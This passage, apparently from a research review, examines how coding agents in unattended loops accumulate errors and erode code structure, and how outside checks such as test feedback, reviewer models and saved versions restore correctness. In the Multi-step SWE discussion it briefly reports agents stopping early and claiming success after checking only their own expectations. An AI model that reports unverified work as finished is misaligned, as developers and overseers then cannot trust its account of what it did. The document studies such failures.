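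| Faulty code stays, only new tests count | Recall in SWE-Milestone | Flat | Harder requests, harm from earlier faults |
| Faulty code stays, old tests count too | SWE-Milestone's score, ChainSWE, SWE-STEPS | Falls as unrepaired faults pile up | Harder requests, harm from earlier faults |
| Correct code replaces the agent's | Isolated runs in SWE-Milestone, SWE-STEPS, EvoCode-Bench and ChainSWE | Flat | Harder requests |

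Ending the run at the first unrepaired failure gives a clear measure of how long an agent can go without one. Because the agent never builds on a known failure, we can't tell whether that failure would have led to more. The agent also has no chance to recover later. Shen and colleagues chose this design to separate the ability to maintain working code from the ability to rescue broken code.

Carrying faulty code forward is closer to what an unattended loop does, and it gives the agent a chance to recover from earlier errors. With steady repair, the curve can level off, as in the random-walk model with correction. Isolated runs, which start each task from correct code, help rule out the possibility that later tasks go worse because they are harder. In ChainSWE, for instance, the later bugs were slightly easier than the earlier ones when agents started from correct code.

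### Steady failure or errors that breed errors

Several of these curves could occur even if errors didn't cause further errors. BOBA-Bench's strict results were close to what a constant failure rate would produce, and StaminaBench's averages are compatible with a constant rate. Constant damage without repair is enough to flatten SWE-Milestone's score.

In EvoCode-Bench, the pass rate across all 13 models fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. If agents had kept failing as often as they did in round 1, only about 2% would have passed round 5. The slower decline doesn't show that agents improve as they go, because the mix of models and tasks changes between rounds. Weaker models mostly drop out early, which leaves the stronger models and the easier tasks, and only some tasks have ten rounds. The overall pass rate can therefore fall more slowly than a constant failure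 rate would predict, even if every model fails more often as its code grows.

ChainSWE's results imply that failures are partly dependent on one another. Averaged over three ways of managing the conversation, GPT-5.5 solved the third bug in 28.2% of the three-bug chains and solved every bug in about 23% of all chains. So at least 70% of its successes on third bugs must have come after it solved the first two. The published figures imply that it solved the third bug at least 50% of the time when it had solved the first two, and at most about 13% of the time otherwise.

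GPT-5.5's successes clustered only when it had to build on its own fixes. If they had clustered just because some chains were harder than others, they should also have clustered when it started from the correct code. From the correct code, it solved every bug in about 24% of chains, fewer than the 33% expected if its results on the three bugs were independent. Jin and colleagues had kept only chains in which another model could solve more than half of the bugs from correct code, which probably explains the shortfall.

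It is harder to say how much of this is new damage. The tests for a later bug also check old behaviour, so a fault left by the first fix can make the third bug count as unsolved even if the agent fixed it properly. In 40% of the failures that Jin and colleagues attributed to the chain, some of the failing tests checked behaviour that should already have worked. BOBA-Bench's comparison after silent misses avoids this problem by counting only the new request's own tests. It is therefore better evidence that one mistake leads to another, although the effect was much smaller.

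### Newer models and real outer loops

Most of the agents in these experiments used models from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, but newer results still show a large gap between single steps and whole projects. *SlopCodeBench* has agents extend programs as their specifications grow. Snorkel AI lists a run on this benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra passed all of a stage's own tests in 31.6% of stages, but passed those and all the tests from earlier stages in only 16.3%.

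*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps, found that models often pass individual steps but rarely complete a whole task. Failed agents had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

An outer loop gives such an agent another turn. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used loops in August on 112 long tasks in eight programming languages. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with an outer loop that kept it going, completed 25% of the tasks. Regressions occurred with every type of loop tested.

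## How the structure of the code decays

Code can pass every test and still become harder to change. Suppose an agent writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, and puts the check for Python files directly in the search function. When a later request adds JavaScript and C++, the agent can either move the language handling into a separate part of the program or add a branch to the search function for each new language. Both versions pass the same tests, but in the second, the search function grows with every language, and anyone who changes it has more cases to check.

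Structural decay is a form of drift, because the reference state covers the code's structure as well as its behaviour, but ordinary tests don't detect it. Researchers have measured this decay in some detail but have had more trouble showing that it makes agents fail.

### A benchmark that leaves the design to the agent

The search tool comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 handwritten problems split into 196 stages. In the first stage, the agent builds a program that searches Python files for exact text and simple text patterns. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code, so that `print($X)` finds every call to `print` and records what is in the brackets. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. Every stage starts a new conversation and only the files carry over,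 as in the Bash version of Ralph.

The specifications in SlopCodeBench describe only the commands or web requests that a program must accept and the output it must produce. The agent chooses the internal design and never sees the tests. It then has to build on its own design decisions, whereas in benchmarks built from the histories of real projects, such as BOBA-Bench and SWE-Milestone, human developers had already made many of the main decisions before the agent started.

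Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the Python version of the benchmark, each in a commercial or open agent program such as Claude Code or Codex. No model passed every test at every stage of any problem.

### Erosion and verbosity

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, it is one plus the number of decisions, such as an "if" or a loop. The timer's first `status` function only subtracted the elapsed minutes from 25, so it had a complexity of 1. Adding a decision to stop the result at zero raises the complexity to 2.

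Orlanski and colleagues combine complexity with length to get what they call a function's mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating. *Erosion* is the share of the program's mass that sits in complex functions, with 10 as the cutoff:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 5 over 25 lines, for a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, and another with a complexity of 20 over 100 lines, for a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Only the second is above the cutoff, so erosion is 200/225, or 0.89. If the agent splits that function into three with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, erosion drops to zero, although the program still makes the same decisions.

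Because of the cutoff, a small edit can change a small program's erosion a lot. If the larger function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, and adding one "if" would raise it to about 0.8. Erosion is therefore more informative as an average over many programs than as a score for one.

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code, such as storing a value in a variable only to use it once:

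verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 60 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 90/200, or 0.45. This is about the average for the agents in this study.

### One function over eight stages

In another problem, called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that manages several kinds of records. It put much of the program's logic into `main`, the function where the program starts. After the first stage, `main` had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. Its complexity rose at every later stage, and after the eighth it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. By the formula above, its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

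At first, `main` used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the last stage, the agent had replaced this with its own loop, which had two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--config FILE` and one for `--config=FILE`. The branches differed only in the name of the option, but the agent never replaced them with a shared helper function. After these branches, `main` had a long series of nested conditions that chose what to do for each kind of record and each command.

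The program can still produce correct results despite this, but anyone changing how it reads options might have to make the same change fourteen times, and could easily miss one.

### Most of the erosion is there from the start

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because the programs grew, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Verbosity rose mainly through duplicated code, which nearly doubled, while the density of lines flagged by the rules barely changed.

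Still, most of the poor structure was in the first draft, and repetition made it only slightly worse. Erosion increased by an average of 0.026 per stage, and problems average between five and six stages, so a typical run added only about 0.12. The average over all stages was 0.68, which implies that erosion was already around 0.6 after the first stage, when the agent had no earlier code to build on. The same calculation for verbosity gives a starting level of about 0.41 and an increase of 0.06.

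The table shows the OpenAI and Anthropic flagship models in order of release, with the usual prompt.

| Model | Stages with every test passing | Stages with their own tests passing | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
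| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models wrote better-structured code with each release, while the structure of code from Anthropic's models got slightly worse. More capable models therefore don't automatically write tidier code. Part of the difference between the companies may come from the agent programs, because each company's models ran in that company's own. Tidier code also wasn't reliably more successful. Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 both passed every test in 10.7% of stages, although Kimi's erosion was 0.76 and GPT 5.4's was 0.51.

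The newest models in the study are from the spring of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's later result on the benchmark suggests that newer models still struggle with these problems. But the result measures only correctness, so GPT-6 Astra's code could be much better or much worse structured than GPT 5.5's.

### Comparison with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, so agent code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose. Average erosion differed little with popularity. It was 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with more than 10,000.

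A high verbosity score isn't always a fault. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. The duplication has drawbacks, but it lets programmers change one implementation without affecting the others.

Orlanski and colleagues also sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history to see how human code changes over time. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects where they could compare the first and last samples, well below the 77% for agents. Verbosity rose in 68% of human projects and 75.5% of agent runs, a much smaller difference.

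Agent code also reportedly decays faster than human code, with erosion growing about five times as much per step. But the steps aren't comparable, because each agent step adds a group of features to a small program, while the work between two sampled human commits could be anything from a small correction to months of development. The comparison is good evidence that agents produced more eroded code under these conditions, but weak evidence that they erode code more for the same amount of work.

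### Asking for better code

The usual prompt in SlopCodeBench tells the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification, and adds "That is all you need to do." Because this does little to encourage an agent to tidy up, Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt asks for clean code and lists things to avoid, including oversized functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor it. The agent received these instructions again at every stage.

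| Model | Prompt | Stages with every test passing | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Usual | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Usual | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
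| GPT 5.5 | Usual | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project, and GPT 5.5 came close to the human average for verbosity. So the gap in structure between agents' code and people's code depends heavily on the agents' instructions.

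The prompts mostly didn't stop the decay, though. Both measures started lower but usually kept rising from stage to stage, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better structure than it started with. In the random-walk model, the prompts moved the starting point much more than they changed the bias.

Better structure didn't bring more correct programs either, at least over runs of this length. GPT 5.5 passed every test in 29 of the 196 stages with the usual prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. Since one early mistake can cause failures in several stages, bad luck on a few problems could account for much of this drop. With all three prompts, GPT 5.5 had almost the same success on each stage's core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows directly.

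### Same behaviour, different structure

In SlopCodeBench, the share of stages in which all core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Poor structure could be one reason, but later stages may also be harder, and by then the agent has inherited its earlier mistakes. SlopCodeBench can't separate these causes because it doesn't have the agent attempt the same stage on a well-structured program with identical behaviour.

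The correlations in the study offer little support for a strong effect. Erosion after one stage had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next. The correlation for the number of lines was somewhat stronger, at −0.21. Cost correlated more strongly with both measures, at 0.17 for erosion and 0.50 for the number of lines. A bigger program takes more reading, whether or not its complexity is concentrated in a few functions.

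*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) makes the missing comparison, though not on long runs. Agents produced a second version of each of six Java and Python codebases. They made three clean codebases messier by copying logic, merging functions and adding dead code, and cleaned up three that had become messy naturally. Both versions had to behave the same way and pass essentially the same tests. The versions differed substantially in cleanliness. In one pair, the cleaner version had 94 violations of the code analyser's rules and the messier one had 2,825.

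Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on both versions. Most of the tasks involved the parts of the code where the two versions differed most. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so structure made no noticeable difference to success. But on the cleaner code, the agent read 7% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

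Even the saving in tokens was uneven. Of the 27 tasks meant to be sensitive to structure, 16 needed fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and 11 needed more. In a library for handling Java programs, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and one task took 35% fewer tokens. In another codebase, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and one task took 8% more tokens.

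Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the code analyser they used to define cleanliness. The company would have benefited more from a finding that clean code helps agents succeed, so the lack of any effect on success is more credible. However, the study tested only one model on single tasks, and pass rates were so high that there was little room for improvement.

### Evidence that structure can matter

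In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect on a different task. They first scored 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests with CodeHealth, a commercial measure from 1 to 10 that penalises features such as deep nesting and overly complex functions. Programs scoring 9 or more counted as healthy. They then asked models to refactor the programs and ran tests to see whether the refactored versions still worked.

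| Model | Healthy programs broken | Other programs broken | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.74 (0.71 to 0.79) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.77) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41 to 1.31) |

All five medium-sized models in the study, including the first two in the table, broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones. For Sonnet and Claude Code the difference could be due to chance, but the data don't show that structure stops mattering once a model is good enough. To save money, Borg and colleagues gave those two only 1,000 of the programs, and the estimated relative reduction in risk was about as large for Claude Code as for the smaller models. The number of broken programs that better structure could have saved clearly shrank,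 from 9–15 per hundred for the smaller models to one or two for Claude Code.

The comparison is also less controlled than the one by Trivedi and Schmitt, because the healthy and unhealthy programs were different programs. A harder contest problem may lead to both more complicated code and more mistakes. A model also has more to rewrite in an unhealthy program, and so more chances to break something. The two lead researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and this result does suit the company.

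The earlier comparisons of checked agent code with human code suggest that the structure of agents' code is not a serious obstacle. Average losses were only about one to six percentage points, and in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment the recent Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.6 points. These comparisons varied who wrote the code rather than how well structured it was, but if agents' structure were a serious obstacle, the losses should have been larger.

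Pan and colleagues looked more closely at 619 cases where the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task. In 36 of them, the agent failed the next task on its own code but solved it on the developers' version. Neither the size or complexity of its earlier change nor the number of other parts that depended on it predicted these failures, though with so few failures the analysis could have missed any link that wasn't strong. They also found tentative evidence that, among tasks the agent couldn't solve on the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed on its own code when its earlier change had been simpler than theirs.

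Patel and colleagues found that building on agent-written code lowered success by 8.2 points on refactoring tasks but only 4.1 points on bug fixes. This difference is consistent with an effect of code structure, but there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and the failures were linked to changed handling of bad input rather than to complexity.

### Why the two kinds of evidence may be compatible

The structure of agents' code does get worse, but the experiments that could show harm to later work mostly find little. This may be because the runs are short. In the controlled comparisons, the agent usually made one or two changes to the code under test, which leaves little time for small disadvantages to add up. SlopCodeBench's runs stop after eight stages at most. Trivedi and Schmitt say they don't know whether the savings they found would build up over a year of work.

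Small codebases could also hide the harm. The median project in Pan and colleagues' study had 1,744 lines, and the typical BOBA-Bench project was smaller. An agent can read all of a program that size, so it matters less where things are. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because the codebases that Trivedi and Schmitt used had about 26,000 to 137,000 lines, and the pass rate still didn't change.

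I think a more serious gap is that hardly anyone has tested bad architecture, meaning poor decisions about how to divide a program into parts. Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately kept the architecture of each pair the same, and Patel and colleagues kept each function's name and inputs. Neither experiment could have detected the search tool's real problem, which is architectural. If the agent scatters its assumptions about Python across the program, it has to find and change all of them to add Rust in the fifth stage.

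The studies may also have missed the failures that poor structure is most likely to cause. When one function handles many cases, a change for one case can break another. Trivedi and Schmitt graded only the new task and didn't check whether the agent had broken other parts of the program. In BOBA-Bench, more than a third of first failures broke only earlier behaviour. Borg and colleagues did test for broken behaviour, and found an effect there. Comparisons that start only from code that has passed its checks can also miss harm from poor structure, because they exclude code in which a tangled function has already led the agent into a mistake. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to inherited mistakes could therefore have begun with structure.

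Poor structure may hinder people instead of agents. An agent can search a 240-line function in seconds, while a person has to understand the function before approving a change to it. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier work linking low CodeHealth to more defects and longer development times in human teams. None of the experiments on agent code had people do the follow-up work. Patel and colleagues considered it, but they would have had to recruit many developers.

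For an unattended loop, the evidence that broken behaviour harms later work is much stronger than the evidence that poor structure does. This affects how much the agent should tidy, because tidying can itself break things. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, a single pass of mostly cautious refactoring by Claude Code broke 4–5% of the programs. The agent couldn't run code, and tests would probably have caught many of these breaks. Without tests, a loop that regularly tidies its code would risk such breaks to save perhaps 7% of its tokens.

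## What an outside check restores

An agent left alone repairs few of the mistakes it misses at first, and each one that remains makes the next request more likely to fail. Correcting a mistake requires a definition of correct behaviour, a measurement of where the code departs from it, and an action that brings the code closer. A coding agent can always edit the files, but the main thing it lacks is a measurement it can trust. Several experiments supplied one through an *outside check*, a verdict on the code that doesn't come from the agent that wrote it.

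### One message after a failure

Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents in BOBA-Bench about as little feedback as possible. When a submission failed the hidden tests, the agent received a message that verification had failed and that it should fix the code, with no details about what was wrong. The agent then had one attempt at a repair before the next request arrived.

One version of the experiment started from individual silent misses and continued the conversation in which the agent had made each one. The table shows how often the agents repaired the miss and how often they then failed the next request's own tests.

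| Model | Misses repaired | Next request failed, after a repair | Next request failed, miss not repaired | Next request failed, code never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 8.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.4% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

Repaired code was about as good to build on as code that had never been wrong. However, the misses that agents repair may be the milder ones, which would bias this comparison in favor of repaired code. In a fairer comparison that counts every miss, repaired or not, the message lowered the failure rate of the next request by 6 to 11 percentage points. Restarting the conversation on the same broken code without the message had brought no improvement, so the agents benefited from the information rather than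 the fresh start.

Cuadron and Gupta also ran whole chains in which the agent received the message after every failed request except the twentieth. This time the agent made each repair in a fresh conversation, given only the earlier specification and the message, much as it would in a Ralph loop. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for the three GPT models it could be due to chance.

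With the message, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 repaired 38%, 39% and 28% of newly failing tests by the next request, about two to three and a half times as many as without it. By a rough comparison, these rates would also put all three on the stable side, where agents repair errors faster than the errors multiply.

But the repairs also broke working code. The share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points for all ten models, although the increase was clear for only four. An agent that starts a repair in a fresh conversation has to work out again how the code fits together, and it can break something else while fixing the fault.

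### What the message needs to say

An agent told only that something is wrong still has to find out what. Cuadron and Gupta tried two ways of helping GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 further. They either added the names of the failing tests to the message or repeated the message without the names after each failed repair, up to eight times.

| Message | GPT-5.6, misses repaired | Kimi K3, misses repaired |
|---|---|---|
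| Bare, once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Bare, up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare, up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Naming the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Telling the agent the names of the tests once helped about as much as rejecting its work three times without explanation. Later rejections helped little, and more than 40% of the misses remained after all eight. An agent that has misread a request will probably look for its mistake in the wrong place after each rejection, but the name of a test can direct it to the requirement it overlooked.

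Naming the tests helped more when repairs took place in fresh conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of faults after one bare message, 28.8% after four, and 44.5% after a single message that named the tests. GPT-6.1 repaired 12.6% after one bare message, only 14.4% after four, and 37.1% when the tests were named. Naming the tests also led to bigger edits, which broke a working test in about 12% of repair rounds, compared with 5–7% for the bare message.

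### False alarms

A check can also reject correct code. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra work through 100 chains each while a fixed share of correct submissions received the same "verification failed" message as wrong ones. The agents kept their conversation throughout, and a chain counted as complete only if every request passed, either initially or after a repair.

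| Check | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Accurate | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects one correct submission in ten | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects every other correct submission | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the gain by at most 2 points, though with 100 chains the true reduction could be several points larger. Rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. After these false alarms, the agents resubmitted the correct code unchanged in about 1% of cases and otherwise edited it. Only 1.4–1.7% of false alarms led to broken code.

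False alarms did more harm when the agent had to respond in a fresh conversation. In the runs with one false alarm per ten correct submissions, 3.5–11.4% of the false alarms led the agent to break a working test, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of chains with an accurate check, 71% when one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, and 67% when one in two did, compared with 69% without a check. An agent that still has its earlier conversation can see why it wrote the code that way, which probably protects correct work. A Ralph loop, which starts each iteration in a fresh conversation, therefore needs a more accurate check than these two models did when they kept their conversations.

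### Other models as reviewers

Hidden tests are rarely available outside a benchmark, so an obvious substitute is a second model that reviews the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, though agents had submitted them all as finished. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one from the same model for the same request. The code's author was hidden from the reviewers, which could write and run tests.

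| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved almost everything, while the GPT models rejected about half of the submissions, whether or not they were correct. Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct submissions from faulty ones. Its false alarms are rare enough to be tolerable, but it would flag fewer than a quarter of the failures the agent missed. If 8.6% of submissions contain a new failure, as in the unattended runs, only about 22% of its rejections would be justified. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is about 9%, barely above the 8.6% expected from rejecting at random, so its rejections carry almost no information.

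Asking reviewers for proof doesn't solve this. Their own tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of pairs. The GPT models also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models', without being told which were their own.

These reviewers had a hard job, because every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it. Some implementations may have failed only because a hidden test was too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites an experiment with different results on Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. But the same models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, so false alarms were a problem there too.

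Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Suppose two reviewers must both approve the code. Reviewer *i* accepts a fraction *fᵢ* of wrong programs and reviewer *j* accepts a fraction *fⱼ*. Gao and colleagues write the share of wrong programs that both accept as

*fᵢfⱼ* + *Dᵢⱼ*

where *Dᵢⱼ* measures how much more often they accept the same wrong program than they would by chance. Only if *D* is zero can the two error rates simply be multiplied.

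Gao and colleagues had two Qwen models of different sizes judge revisions of short functions. Each model accepted the 70% of revisions it rated highest, and the reported figures imply that each let through roughly a tenth of the wrong programs. If their errors had been independent, about 1% of the wrong programs would have passed both, but *D* was 0.06, so about 7% did. The second model therefore caught only a small part of the errors that the better one missed. DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company, made errors nearly independent of the larger Qwen model's. But it was a poor judge, and 24% of the programs it accepted were wrong, compared with 4–5% for the Qwen models.

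Adding a review by a different model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete, which makes the comparison less certain.

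*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives another reason for weak reviews. A reviewer that sees only the code can check it only against itself. It may notice that two functions disagree, but not that both do something nobody asked for. For the Pomodoro timer, such a reviewer could not know that sessions should stop at 25 minutes.

Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded runs under different rules for when to stop. When a run stopped as soon as the model declared its program correct, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the program to pass a set of visible tests supplied from outside reduced this to 2.4%. In BOBA-Bench, a passing test run was almost no indication that the code was correct, but the agents there relied largely on tests they had written themselves.

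### Noticing a fault and fixing it

An agent can fail to notice a fault that it could easily repair. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured noticing and repairing separately. They had agents write programs that ran without a model, for example to play an arcade game or adjust the number of servers behind a service. The agents improved the programs over several rounds and wrote checks to detect when something no longer worked. The researchers then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible, and counted a program as failed if it lost more than half of its score.

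For programs by Codex, the checks missed 52% and 55% of the failures in two arcade games, 64% in the server task and 89% in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They caught every failure only in a fifth task, a survival game with eight failures. Yet when the researchers called Codex again without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in the game Seaquest and all 92 in the server task and AppWorld.

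A program's own check can miss a total failure. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7–9% of failures in the two arcade games and the server task, and two of the eight in the survival game. The rule couldn't be used in AppWorld, where the program had no way to observe its own success.

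These repair rates are far above the 29–45% in BOBA-Bench, probably because Codex could run its program in the changed environment and see whether it succeeded. It didn't matter whether the call came with a detailed report, a bare alert or nothing. In BOBA-Bench, the agent couldn't run the hidden tests, so even after the message it had no reliable way to tell whether a repair had worked.

A better repair agent helps little if it isn't called when a program fails. In simulated ten-day runs, Cao and colleagues compared failing programs' total scores with that of a program whose environment hadn't changed. The failing programs kept about 36% of that score if the agent was never called, and 46–56% if their own checks triggered it. A separate monitor that learned what normal runs looked like raised this to 81–83%. Keeping the programs' own checks but replacing the agent with a perfect repairer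 would have added only 1–3 points.

After one paragraph of instructions told Codex that only its checks would call it back, it wrote new checks that missed 6% of failures in Seaquest, down from 69%, and none in AppWorld, down from 95%. Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed 84–100%. The experiment changed the environment of finished programs, so it doesn't show that the paragraph would help an agent find mistakes in code it keeps rewriting.

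Agents seem to need an outside check partway through a series of changes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that grow over several stages, agents left an earlier error unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Their own tests also became less reliable after a failure. When those tests passed, the code still failed the current stage's hidden tests in 28.7% of runs if the previous stage had succeeded, and in 75.5% if it had failed.

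### Feedback about the wrong version

Even an accurate test report can do harm if it describes an earlier version of the code. Gao and colleagues took 27 short functions that already worked and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model revise each one five times, starting from the working version each time, with the option of leaving it unchanged. The model broke the code in 4 of 135 attempts when given an up-to-date test report, and in 34 of 135 when given a failure report from an earlier, incorrect version.

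Some of this harm came from adding text, regardless of its content. The model broke 17 programs when given a neutral passage of the same length, and the difference between this result and the one with the outdated report could be due to chance. The difference between the results with current and outdated reports was much clearer.

In one case, a function had to encrypt text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet, but an earlier version had shifted letters by twelve. When a smaller Qwen model was given the failure report from that version, it changed the correct four back to twelve in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were correct, but the report presented them as evidence about the current program. A Ralph loop could create the same confusion if a note about a failing test stays in the to-do list after the agent has fixed the bug.

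Gao and colleagues' remedy is to tie each test report to the exact code it describes. The program that runs the loop stores a *hash* of the code and another of the tests with the results. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents that changes whenever they do. Before the agent uses a report, the program computes both hashes again. If either has changed, it discards the report and reruns the tests.

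In the recorded runs, this rule would have prevented all 34 cases of damage from outdated reports. But the 14B model also broke correct code 35 times under the other conditions, and checking the report's age can't prevent that.

### Restoring a saved version

A *saved version* is an earlier state of the code that passed its checks and that the loop can restore. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, the program that runs the loop tests each change the agent proposes on a separate copy. If the change passes, it becomes the new saved version. Otherwise, the loop restores the old one. The agent must also state whether it wants to keep the code, change it or ask for help, so that a reply without any code can't overwrite a working program. In the recorded runs, saving versions would have blocked 67 of the 69 cases in which the 14B model broke correct code.

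A recorded run can't show how the agent would have continued after a rejection, so Gao and colleagues also ran a live trial of 540 runs. The 7B Qwen model started from a correct or a wrong version of each of the 27 functions and had up to three steps. Half of the runs used the safeguards, with extra tests used to decide which changes to admit.

| Starting program | Correct at the end, without safeguards | Correct at the end, with safeguards |
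|---|---|---|
| Correct (135 runs per group) | 122 | 135 |
| Wrong (135 runs per group) | 100 | 93 |

The safeguards prevented all observed damage but also reduced repair, probably because some repairs need two edits and the loop discards the first when the program still fails after it. The safeguards also made the loop slower to accept work as finished. It accepted a correct program in 211 of 270 runs with safeguards and in 219 without. The trial aimed to show that this loss was below 5 percentage points but did not.

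Neither difference is statistically reliable. All 13 cases of damage came from three functions, so the safeguards may have helped less than the table suggests. If they do eliminate damage, they become more valuable the longer a loop runs. In the two-state model, the trial's rates would eventually make 88% of programs correct without safeguards and 100% with them, because a loop with safeguards could keep retrying failed repairs and would never break a correct program. In practice, the share would stay below 100% because the loop would be unable to repair some faults.

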